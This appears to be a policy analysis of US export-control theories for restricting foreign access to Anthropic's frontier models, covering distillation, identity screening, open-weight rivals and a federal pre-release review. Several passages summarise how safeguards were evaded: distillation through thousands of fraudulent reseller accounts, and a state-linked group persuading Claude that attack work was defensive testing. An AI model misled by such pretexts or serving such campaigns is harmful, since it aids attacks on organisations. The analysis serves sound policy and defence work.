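If Anthropic copies Fable 5's weights from the United States to a server in another country, that is an export under the EAR's ordinary definition, even though the transfer is electronic. Whether Anthropic needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and any letter from BIS. The EAR make an exception for unclassified files that stay encrypted from end to end and that the sender does not intentionally store in a country under an American arms embargo. That exception would cover an encrypted backup more easily than a working copy, because a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

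If a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's office in California learns controlled technology from the weights she works on, Anthropic has made a deemed export to Canada, even though the weights stay in the building. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release. But weights, like object code, run on a computer and are not usefully readable by a person, and if a court treated them like object code, the deemed-export rule would not apply. It is also less clear that there is a release if she only runs experiments through internal tools that never show her the file. The 2011 cloud opinion would not help Anthropic much, because it concerned customers' data, and here the technology is the company's own.

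Commerce evidently thought such employees were covered. The June 26 exemption for them expressly included deemed exports, as Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

Suppose a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 to improve a cover letter. He is abroad, so the deemed-export rule does not apply, and Commerce would have to show that Anthropic sent him something the EAR cover. Anthropic did not send him the model. The improved letter did cross the border, but it is not information necessary to develop, produce or use any item, so it falls outside the definition of technology. If he made the same request while visiting Buffalo, he would be a foreign person in the United States, but Anthropic still would not have revealed any technology or source code to him. Nearly all of Fable 5's foreign use was probably closer to this case than to any of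 the others.

The hardest case arises when a foreign engineer asks how to fix a production problem and the answer describes an unpublished method for making a controlled semiconductor part. The answer is technology under the EAR, and Anthropic has sent it abroad in writing. That looks like an export, and it would probably be a deemed export if the engineer were in Texas on a work visa. Whether it needed a licence would depend on the part and the country. If the method were already in a public textbook, the EAR would not apply.

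Responsibility is less clear than it would be if an employee had emailed the method, because Anthropic did not know what the model would write. In 2009 BIS decided that a cloud customer, not the provider, is responsible for exporting the results of the customer's own computing. But that customer had supplied the data, whereas here the controlled information came from the model. A developer that had already seen its model give such answers would find it hard to claim that it did not expect another.

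### Other arguments for the order

The fourth case gives Commerce its most promising argument. Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use controlled items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. It also fits the officials' fear of cyberattacks.

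The Harvard Law Review objected that Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models, did not mention answers and did not identify any controlled items that the answers might help someone build. Answers that do not yet exist are also, at most, potential access. Rozenshtein acknowledged that to justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. The evidence on this was disputed. Even if Commerce were right, the theory would justify requiring a licence for certain kinds of hacking help much more easily than for help with cover letters.

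Another possible argument relies on distillation, which means training a competing model on the answers a model gives to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If a foreign company can copy a model's abilities through the API, Commerce could argue that giving it access amounts to handing over the model. Reports suggested that officials worried about a China-linked group distilling Mythos. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), that account had a single source and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue.

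Distillation is a serious problem, but it does not fit the definition of release very well. The distiller gets a new model that behaves somewhat like the original, but not the original's weights. Harvard Law Review compared distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled person can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet BIS does not treat the transfer of object code as a deemed export. Likewise, the possibility that a few users will distill a model is not a good reason to treat everyone's access as a release.

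In its 2016 rule, BIS explained that someone who uses a password or hacks into a database to take controlled technology causes the release, and that the company storing the technology does not unless it was part of the scheme. By the same reasoning, if distillation were a release, the distiller would be responsible for it. Commerce could then try to punish the distiller, but it would have less reason to demand a licence from the developer of the copied model.

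Sanctions law does not use the word "export". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency, and the Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. In its 2009 opinion, BIS reminded the cloud provider that it might still need a Treasury licence for some customers. So American law can restrict a service sold over the internet when the customer is in a sanctioned country.

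It is much less clear that sanctions law could reach every foreigner. The Berman Amendment applies directly to sanctions, and Harvard Law Review notes that Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. The emergency order on information technology would not help much either. President Trump issued it in 2019 mainly to keep dangerous foreign products out of the United States, and it requires officials to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries. Commerce also cannot simply use Treasury's broader powers, because they come from a different statute.

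The EAR contain a narrower alternative that does not depend on whether answering a prompt counts as a release. They restrict certain activities by Americans anywhere, including support for weapons programmes and for some military-intelligence users, whether or not anyone exports an item. In 2009, BIS explained that these restrictions can apply to cloud services if the provider knows the services will directly assist a prohibited activity, or is aware of a high probability that they will. Commerce could use this approach against a developer that was knowingly serving the GRU, but could not easily use it to cut off millions of people about whom the developer knows nothing suspicious. That is perhaps why it would have been of little use on June 12.

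If access counted as a release, the consequences would extend well beyond Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies might have to control every tool that passes requests to a restricted model. A Chicago firm whose sales software used Fable 5 in the background might have to keep an Indian employee from using that software, even if she had never heard of the model. Mayer Brown thought the same reasoning could apply to other cloud products, especially security tools that look for software vulnerabilities.

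### The control on weights, the bill and the lawsuit

The United States has had a rule on model weights since January 2025, though it has never really enforced it. The AI Diffusion Rule mainly governed where companies could sell advanced chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published them. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies generally had until May 15 to comply. Commerce abandoned the rule in May.

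In August 2026 BIS's online regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule's provision on weights, although many accounts treat the rule as gone. The provision makes weights produced abroad subject to the EAR if the developer trained them in a facility that relies on certain controlled chips, and it also covers modified versions of those weights. In June, Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* described the May 2025 announcement as a statement of intent to rescind the rule and not enforce it. Reddie likewise described the entry on weights as unenforced. Commerce therefore had a written control on weights available when it sent Anthropic the letter, but using it would have meant reviving a policy it had publicly condemned.

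It would also have solved only part of the problem, because a control on weights covers the server abroad and probably the researcher in California, but not the user in Toronto. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put powerful models in a temporary class, 0Y521, while it decides how to treat them permanently. That would at least show every developer which abilities worry the government, but it would not make answering a prompt an export either.

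The Remote Access Security Act would change that by amending the 2018 act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items that the EAR cover. The House passed it in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, mainly to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by renting chips through the cloud. It was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is useful but not conclusive evidence of this, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has, and only the House had voted on this one.

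A court could have settled the matter sooner. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal district court in Washington to set aside the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority by treating access as a release, and that Fable 5 and its answers are protected informational materials. The company would have had to overcome the 2018 act's exemption from ordinary judicial review, although courts can sometimes hear a claim that an agency acted entirely outside its powers despite such an exemption.

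Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed the suit. The government could then argue that the case was moot, and Legion could answer that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Public accounts of the case don't mention a ruling on Legion's arguments. Until a court rules on them or Congress changes the law, Commerce can threaten another developer with the same theory, and the risk of criminal penalties gives that developer a strong reason to comply before contesting the order.

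### Why renting chips is different

In November BIS began to regulate one kind of remote access. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in a data centre in another country and use them to train its own models. BIS already required a licence for chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices were, but it had not generally stopped a Malaysian data centre from buying chips and renting them to a Chinese customer.

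The new rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

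The November rule depends on the chips themselves having been exported, so it does not establish a government power over remote access in general. BIS can require whoever sells chips to the data centre in Malaysia to obtain a licence if the chips will serve a Chinese company. It may also have some control after delivery, because the EAR treat a change in an exported item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer that can need its own licence. BIS described the rule as bringing remote access into line with its controls on physical shipments, and it did not have to claim that renting out a chip exports the chip.

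When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to a model running in Virginia, the server and the weights stay in the United States, so there is no earlier shipment for BIS to put conditions on. Renting a chip in the same building to a Chinese company over the internet raises much the same problem, which is one reason the House wanted the Remote Access Security Act.

The two services also differ in ways that affect how well a licence would work. A company training a large model needs thousands of chips for weeks or months. It signs a contract, pays a large bill and has a headquarters that the data centre can look up. A threshold of "significant" computing power makes sense for training because the danger grows with the amount used. But a model can have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom use very little computing power, and one answer might be enough to cause serious harm. The developer usually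 knows less about each user than a data centre knows about a major tenant, but it can read requests and block some of them. The cloud provider in BIS's 2009 opinion could not do this because it could not see what its customers were running.

BIS could apply the reasoning of the November rule to models in one situation, when a developer has exported the weights. A developer that copies its weights to a data centre in Dublin to give European customers faster answers has exported them, and BIS could require a licence that limits who may use the model there. A customer could then need permission to send a prompt to the copy in Dublin but not to send the same prompt to the same model in Virginia.

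## Would restricting access by nationality work, and what does it cost?

Even if Congress settled the legal question and let Commerce require a licence whenever a foreigner uses a powerful model over the internet, the provider would still have to work out which users are foreigners. In June, Anthropic had "no reliable way" to do so in real time. A provider could do better with months to prepare, but the people the government most wants to exclude will also try hardest to get past the screening.

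### What a provider knows about its users

Providers collect a lot of account information, mainly to get paid and to stop abuse. Very little of it shows whether someone is an American citizen or permanent resident, the distinction that matters under the export rules.

| Information | What it shows | Why it does not settle nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Who pays, and often a billing address | A French student in Boston may have an American card, and an American in Paris a French one |
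| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | A user in Moscow can route the connection through Chicago |
| Driving licence | Name, age and usually an address | Most American licences do not show citizenship |
| Passport | One nationality | The holder may also be an American citizen or permanent resident |
| Business account | The company that signed the contract | Its staff and customers may come from anywhere |

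The easiest method would be to block foreign network addresses, but that would cut off American tourists in Rome and admit a Russian officer living in Virginia. A provider has to check documents showing users' nationality to screen them more accurately.

Anthropic had already started checking some users' IDs for other reasons. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*, the company said in April that some users would have to upload a government-issued ID and a live selfie to verify their age. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic's updated privacy policy also mentions nationality data, and presumed this was a response to the Commerce order. That is probably wrong, because Anthropic published the policy on June 8, four days before Lutnick's letter, and an Anthropic engineer said the checks had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

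The checks would not have been enough to restrict access by nationality. They apply only to consumer accounts, as PPC Land reported, and only to a small group of users whom Anthropic has flagged. Gizmodo also pointed out that foreigners living in the United States on visas can get driving licences, so a licence does not prove citizenship.

Business accounts are harder to screen. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a commercial customer, not Anthropic, controls the personal data that its own users enter. If a Chicago company builds an app on Claude and sells it to two million people, Anthropic deals with the company and may never learn who those people are. Some requests come from autonomous agents, without a person typing them. Anthropic could require every business customer to screen its own users, but thousands of companies would then have to do the screening that Anthropic itself could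 not do in June.

There is also a black market in accounts. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes "account farms" that open accounts in bulk, services that supply phone numbers to get through sign-up checks, and brokers who create fake credentials. Some of these operators exploit people who provide their own biometric data, so a real face and passport could belong to someone who has never used the account.

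### How small errors add up

In an illustrative example, a provider has 200 million accounts, of which Americans and permanent residents hold 60 million and other foreigners hold 140 million. Even if the provider's screening classifies 99% of each group correctly, which is optimistic, it blocks 600,000 people who are entitled to use the model and admits 1.4 million who are not. If all 600,000 appeal and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each case, the reviews take 150,000 hours, or a year's work for about 75 people.

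Suppose that hostile intelligence services hold 1,000 of the foreign accounts. These services can buy good false identities, so assume that half of their accounts pass the screening, whereas only ten would pass if they failed as often as other foreign accounts. The provider would then shut out more than 138 million foreigners to remove 500 dangerous accounts. The other 500 would look like verified Americans, which may make them harder to find.

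With vetted access, the provider instead leaves the ordinary model open to everyone and reserves its most dangerous functions, such as writing working exploits, for organizations that apply and pass a review. If 1,000 organizations apply and a reviewer spends 20 hours on each, the vetting takes about ten people working full-time for a year. If reviewers wrongly admitted 1% of the applicants, ten unsuitable organizations would get access, few enough for the provider to watch closely.

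Anthropic already had a version of vetted access, with Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5 for everyone else. Vetting has its own problems. Officials objected to a South Korean company on the partner list for the earlier Mythos model, and any approved company could hire a spy or have its passwords stolen. The arrangement also depends on the public model's filters, because anyone who defeats them gets the reserved functions without applying. Reddie adds that vetting makes companies the gatekeepers of strategically important technology, although they have commercial reasons to let customers in. Still, a reviewer can ask an organization why it needs to write exploits, and the answer is more informative than its employees' nationalities.

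### Copying a model through its answers

For national security reasons, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but Chinese developers got access anyway. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three of them of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

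The developers bought access from resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, the reseller replaced it with another. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Across the three campaigns, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not look strange for a busy programmer.

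Anthropic detected the campaigns mainly by looking at behaviour across accounts. An innocent request, such as one for careful data analysis, becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized bursts. Some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces useful training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

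Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the accusation. In September, however, three US security agencies named six Chinese developers, including these three, in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the agencies concluded that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere distil models, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and often legitimate method, but objects to competitors using it on Claude without permission.

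Better defences against distillation seem to have had some effect. In November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A single anonymous source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, though Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week. These safeguards differ from nationality screening because they look for suspicious patterns whoever the user is. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that one safeguard, which Anthropic introduced in October, stops users from editing the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning.

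Identity checks could still help a little by making fraudulent accounts more expensive, which would matter to a developer that needs 20,000 of them but not to a spy who needs only one. Ordinary accounts are enough for serious misuse. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, after persuading it that the work was defensive security testing. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the misuse it had disrupted over the previous eight months. All but one of the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the Commerce order did not cover. Fable 5 had been available for only part of that time, so these cases are weak evidence of how dangerous it is, but they show that attackers find the older models useful.

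### Open-weight substitutes

An attacker who cannot get an account can download an open-weight model. On July 16, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights by the end of the month, which it did. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well the model could hack and published their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

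The institutes ran two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It measures how far the model gets from triggering each flaw towards taking control of the target (arbitrary code execution). The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete the attack by itself.

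| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | None reported | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The ExploitBench averages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leading American models, especially at the hardest part of writing an exploit. But it completed one network attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in either test.

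The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the network's designers had deliberately left a way through. The assessment was also preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the ratings of other models, which came from a wider range of tests.

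The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but ordinary customers get the models with the safeguards on. A hacker choosing between Kimi K3 and the public version of Fable 5 is therefore choosing between a weaker model that will try to help and a stronger one that will often refuse. If the filters work, losing his Fable 5 account would hardly hinder him. Losing access could hinder him a great deal if he has found a way around the filters or can use Mythos 5. This makes the case for restricting access strongest when safeguards are weak or can be bypassed.

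Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at other tasks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on Fable's answers. The Decoder suggested that, if so, Moonshot would have collected few answers about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block them. Moonshot would have had to work fast, since Fable 5 had been online for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 appeared. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model makes that speed more plausible, but the weak hacking scores alone do not prove distillation.

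Before Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI thought its tests slightly underestimated open models. It also warned that the result could not show how quickly open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that had made some of the largest advances it had ever measured.

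### What the June order cost

For two weeks, the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who worked on safeguards. It also had no exception for foreign testers. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's defences before release, and under the order Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it test the repaired version. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks. A permanent nationality rule would exclude foreign researchers from that work but would not stop criminals from looking for jailbreaks.

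Businesses in allied countries lost both models without warning. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the order, alleged that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly harmed its business. Customers who bought the models through a large cloud company were no better protected than Anthropic's direct customers, because the order bound the developer. Using a second cloud provider therefore didn't protect a firm that relied on a single model.

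Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, wrote that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities before the shutdown. He argued that the order deprived American defenders of one of their best tools and did little for security, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available to everyone. Anthropic's own tests found that weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results, which supports his point about security for the bypass that officials knew about. The tests do not show that GPT-5.5 could replace everything Mythos 5 can do. If it could, defenders would also have lost little, since they could use GPT-5.5 instead.

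The effect on trust may last longer than the 18 days. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that President Macron publicly cautioned European governments against relying on AI that could disappear from one day to the next. His concern is understandable, since the order treated allies and adversaries alike. A French hospital with no connection to the dispute lost access the same evening as everyone else and could not have prevented it.

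### Planning for access that can disappear

Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at the University of Surrey on computer security and AI respectively, developed this concern into advice for countries without their own frontier developer. They argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June order showed another government can withdraw that access in days. Attackers can use open-weight models or fraudulent accounts, so a country could lose the best tools for defending itself while still facing attackers whose tools are nearly as good.

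Some people compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington, and Russia and China built their own.

Most countries cannot copy that solution for AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that a single large training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They recommend several cheaper protections together:

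- **Guarantees of access.** Governments should negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies when access ends.
- **Domestic computing.** For tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a country can run capable models on its own soil for government and essential services.
- **An open-weight fallback.** Organizations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as well. They should store the weights locally and regularly practise switching over.
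- **Shared facilities.** Small countries can pay for computing centres together.
- **Skilled people.** A country needs staff who can test, adapt and run the models it has, and reasons for them to stay.
- **Ordinary security.** Most intruders still exploit basic weaknesses such as unpatched systems, so a country short of money gets more protection from fixing those than from training a model.

The United Kingdom is already doing much of this. Its public computing capacity for AI grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, and its AI Security Institute can evaluate models itself. But Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country in Britain's position has a diplomatic problem more than a technical one, because it cannot buy a guarantee that the US government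 won't restrict its access.

The open-weight fallback is the most useful part of this advice, but also the least secure. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialized chips, so a government that has stored the weights still needs a data centre. The supply of new models could also stop. China might restrict its companies' future releases. In July, reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models alarmed much of the American technology industry. By mid-October, according to Zhou, the US government had not put any of the developers accused of distillation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Neither government could delete weights that a country had already stored, but those weights would gradually fall behind newer models.

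Woodward and Rogoyski argue that losing access to a closed model matters even if capable open models will spread whatever governments do. Even if a restriction fails in the end, they write, "it fails slowly", and a country that spends months without the best models during a period of rapid progress suffers real harm. They also think it would be imprudent to plan on AI's hacking abilities levelling off, because the best public models completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack in early 2026 as they had 18 months before. Their case soon grew stronger. In March no public model had finished that attack, but by July the strongest were finishing a similar one in most attempts.

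The June order could also be a one-off, since Commerce withdrew it within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, though they acknowledge that one episode is thin evidence for a lasting pattern. But Lutnick explicitly reserved the right to bring the controls back, and keeping a second model available, or a stored copy of an open one, is a fairly cheap precaution.

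### What a delay is worth

The best argument for restrictions is that they delay attackers, even if they eventually fail. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the most capable systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. For example, if a bank finds a flaw in June and fixes it in July, an attacker whose model can't exploit it until October is too late.

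Cody accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment have slowed China, but he argues that a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. This is true of open-weight models, but Fable 5's weights stayed on servers, so a rival could copy its behaviour only through its answers, slowly and incompletely. Restricting a closed model can therefore delay rivals, even if accounts leak and substitutes eventually catch up.

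Delaying attackers helps only if defenders can use the time. During the first two weeks of the June order, neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 was available to anyone, so defenders couldn't use them to look for flaws and were delayed along with any attackers who lost access. A staged release makes better use of the delay by giving security teams a dangerous ability several months before the public, so that they can use it to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic had been doing roughly this with its earlier Mythos model since April.

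Choosing which security teams get access by nationality would waste some of the benefit. When Commerce let Mythos 5 return on June 26, its list contained American institutions. Woodward and Rogoyski want similar access for allied cyber agencies, essential services and the teams that respond to attacks. The United States would gain from this too, because countries use much of the same software. If an engineer in Oslo finds and reports a flaw in a popular browser, the repair also protects computers in Ohio.

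## What does the voluntary federal review of new models add?

President Trump had already signed an order on June 2 that could give defenders this kind of head start. It directed agencies to design a voluntary review in which developers show the government a powerful model early and then let selected organizations use it before everyone else. Officials finished the design in August, too late for the Anthropic dispute, and have kept it private. The order gives officials a better chance of learning about a dangerous model before its release, but no power to block that release.

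### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was already examining unreleased models under agreements with their developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

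CAISI tests models before and after release. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. That is about two a month since the first agreements. Chris Fall, CAISI's new director, said the new agreements would help it "scale our work".

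The announcement says the results are meant to inform the government and help developers make voluntary improvements. It mentions no power to delay a release. It also calls CAISI industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI, but within a month the President gave the new review's central decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks.

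### What the order set up

Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

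The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others. Read strictly, that phrase refers to the threshold, so it is unclear who decides whether a particular model has reached it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, took the phrase to cover the designation of models too. That is probably right in practice, since few people outside the NSA will be able to dispute a score on a classified test. Commerce has only a consulting role, and officials added that role after an earlier draft in May, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

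A developer that takes part would go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. It works with officials to choose "trusted partners", which then get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run only until the partners get the model, so the whole process up to public release could take much longer than a month. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

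The partner stage is probably the most valuable part of the order. A small bank has no team that could use a covered model well, but it benefits when a partner finds a flaw in software it uses. Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA is to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

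Government access is subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These terms mainly protect the developer, because an unreleased model would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign spy. The order does not require officials to publish what they find, even after the model is on sale.

Officials cannot use the section of Trump's order on the new review as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the order leaves their powers under other laws untouched, and ten days after it was issued, Lutnick used the export rules to demand a licence. Companies also cannot sue to enforce the order, because Trump included the usual clause that it creates no legal rights.

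Lawyers therefore advised clients to take the voluntary review seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed to the "significant institutional architecture" behind it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules, and said the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

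### OpenAI's staged release

The administration tried a version of this process on OpenAI before the framework existed. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked the company to initially offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

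OpenAI complied the next day. In its announcement, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026), the company said it had shown officials the model's capabilities and was starting with a few trusted partners "at their request". WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but that its executives could not explain how the White House was judging the names. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a general launch on July 9, after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives.

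OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). It also said that a staggered rollout was not its preferred way to release models. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had kept its best model from most of its customers for 13 days because officials asked it to, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

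The staged release still did much less damage than the order against Anthropic. Nobody lost a model they were already using, approved partners could start work at once, and OpenAI planned to add some international partners within a week. The weakness of this approach was that the government published no standard, so other developers could not learn which test results had worried or reassured officials.

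### An unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was finished by its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official said that was no reason to "broadcast" the framework to everyone. The next day, officials went through it with those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reported that the companies agreed to it, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House did not announce any agreements.

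Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. The right-hand column below is based on Nolan and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| | Executive Order 14409 | The August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that reach a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
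| Who reviews them | The NSA's director makes the key determination | Officials from several agencies, with no single office in charge |
| When | For up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | For up to 30 days, using a version as close to release as possible |
| How they protect the model | Terms on confidentiality, security and nondisclosure | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
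| Trusted partners | The developer and the government select them together | Names not public; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials consider most dangerous. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for companies to plan releases, because they need a rough idea of where it is. Publishing the rules on who carries out the review, what they do with their findings and how the review ends would reveal nothing about hacking.

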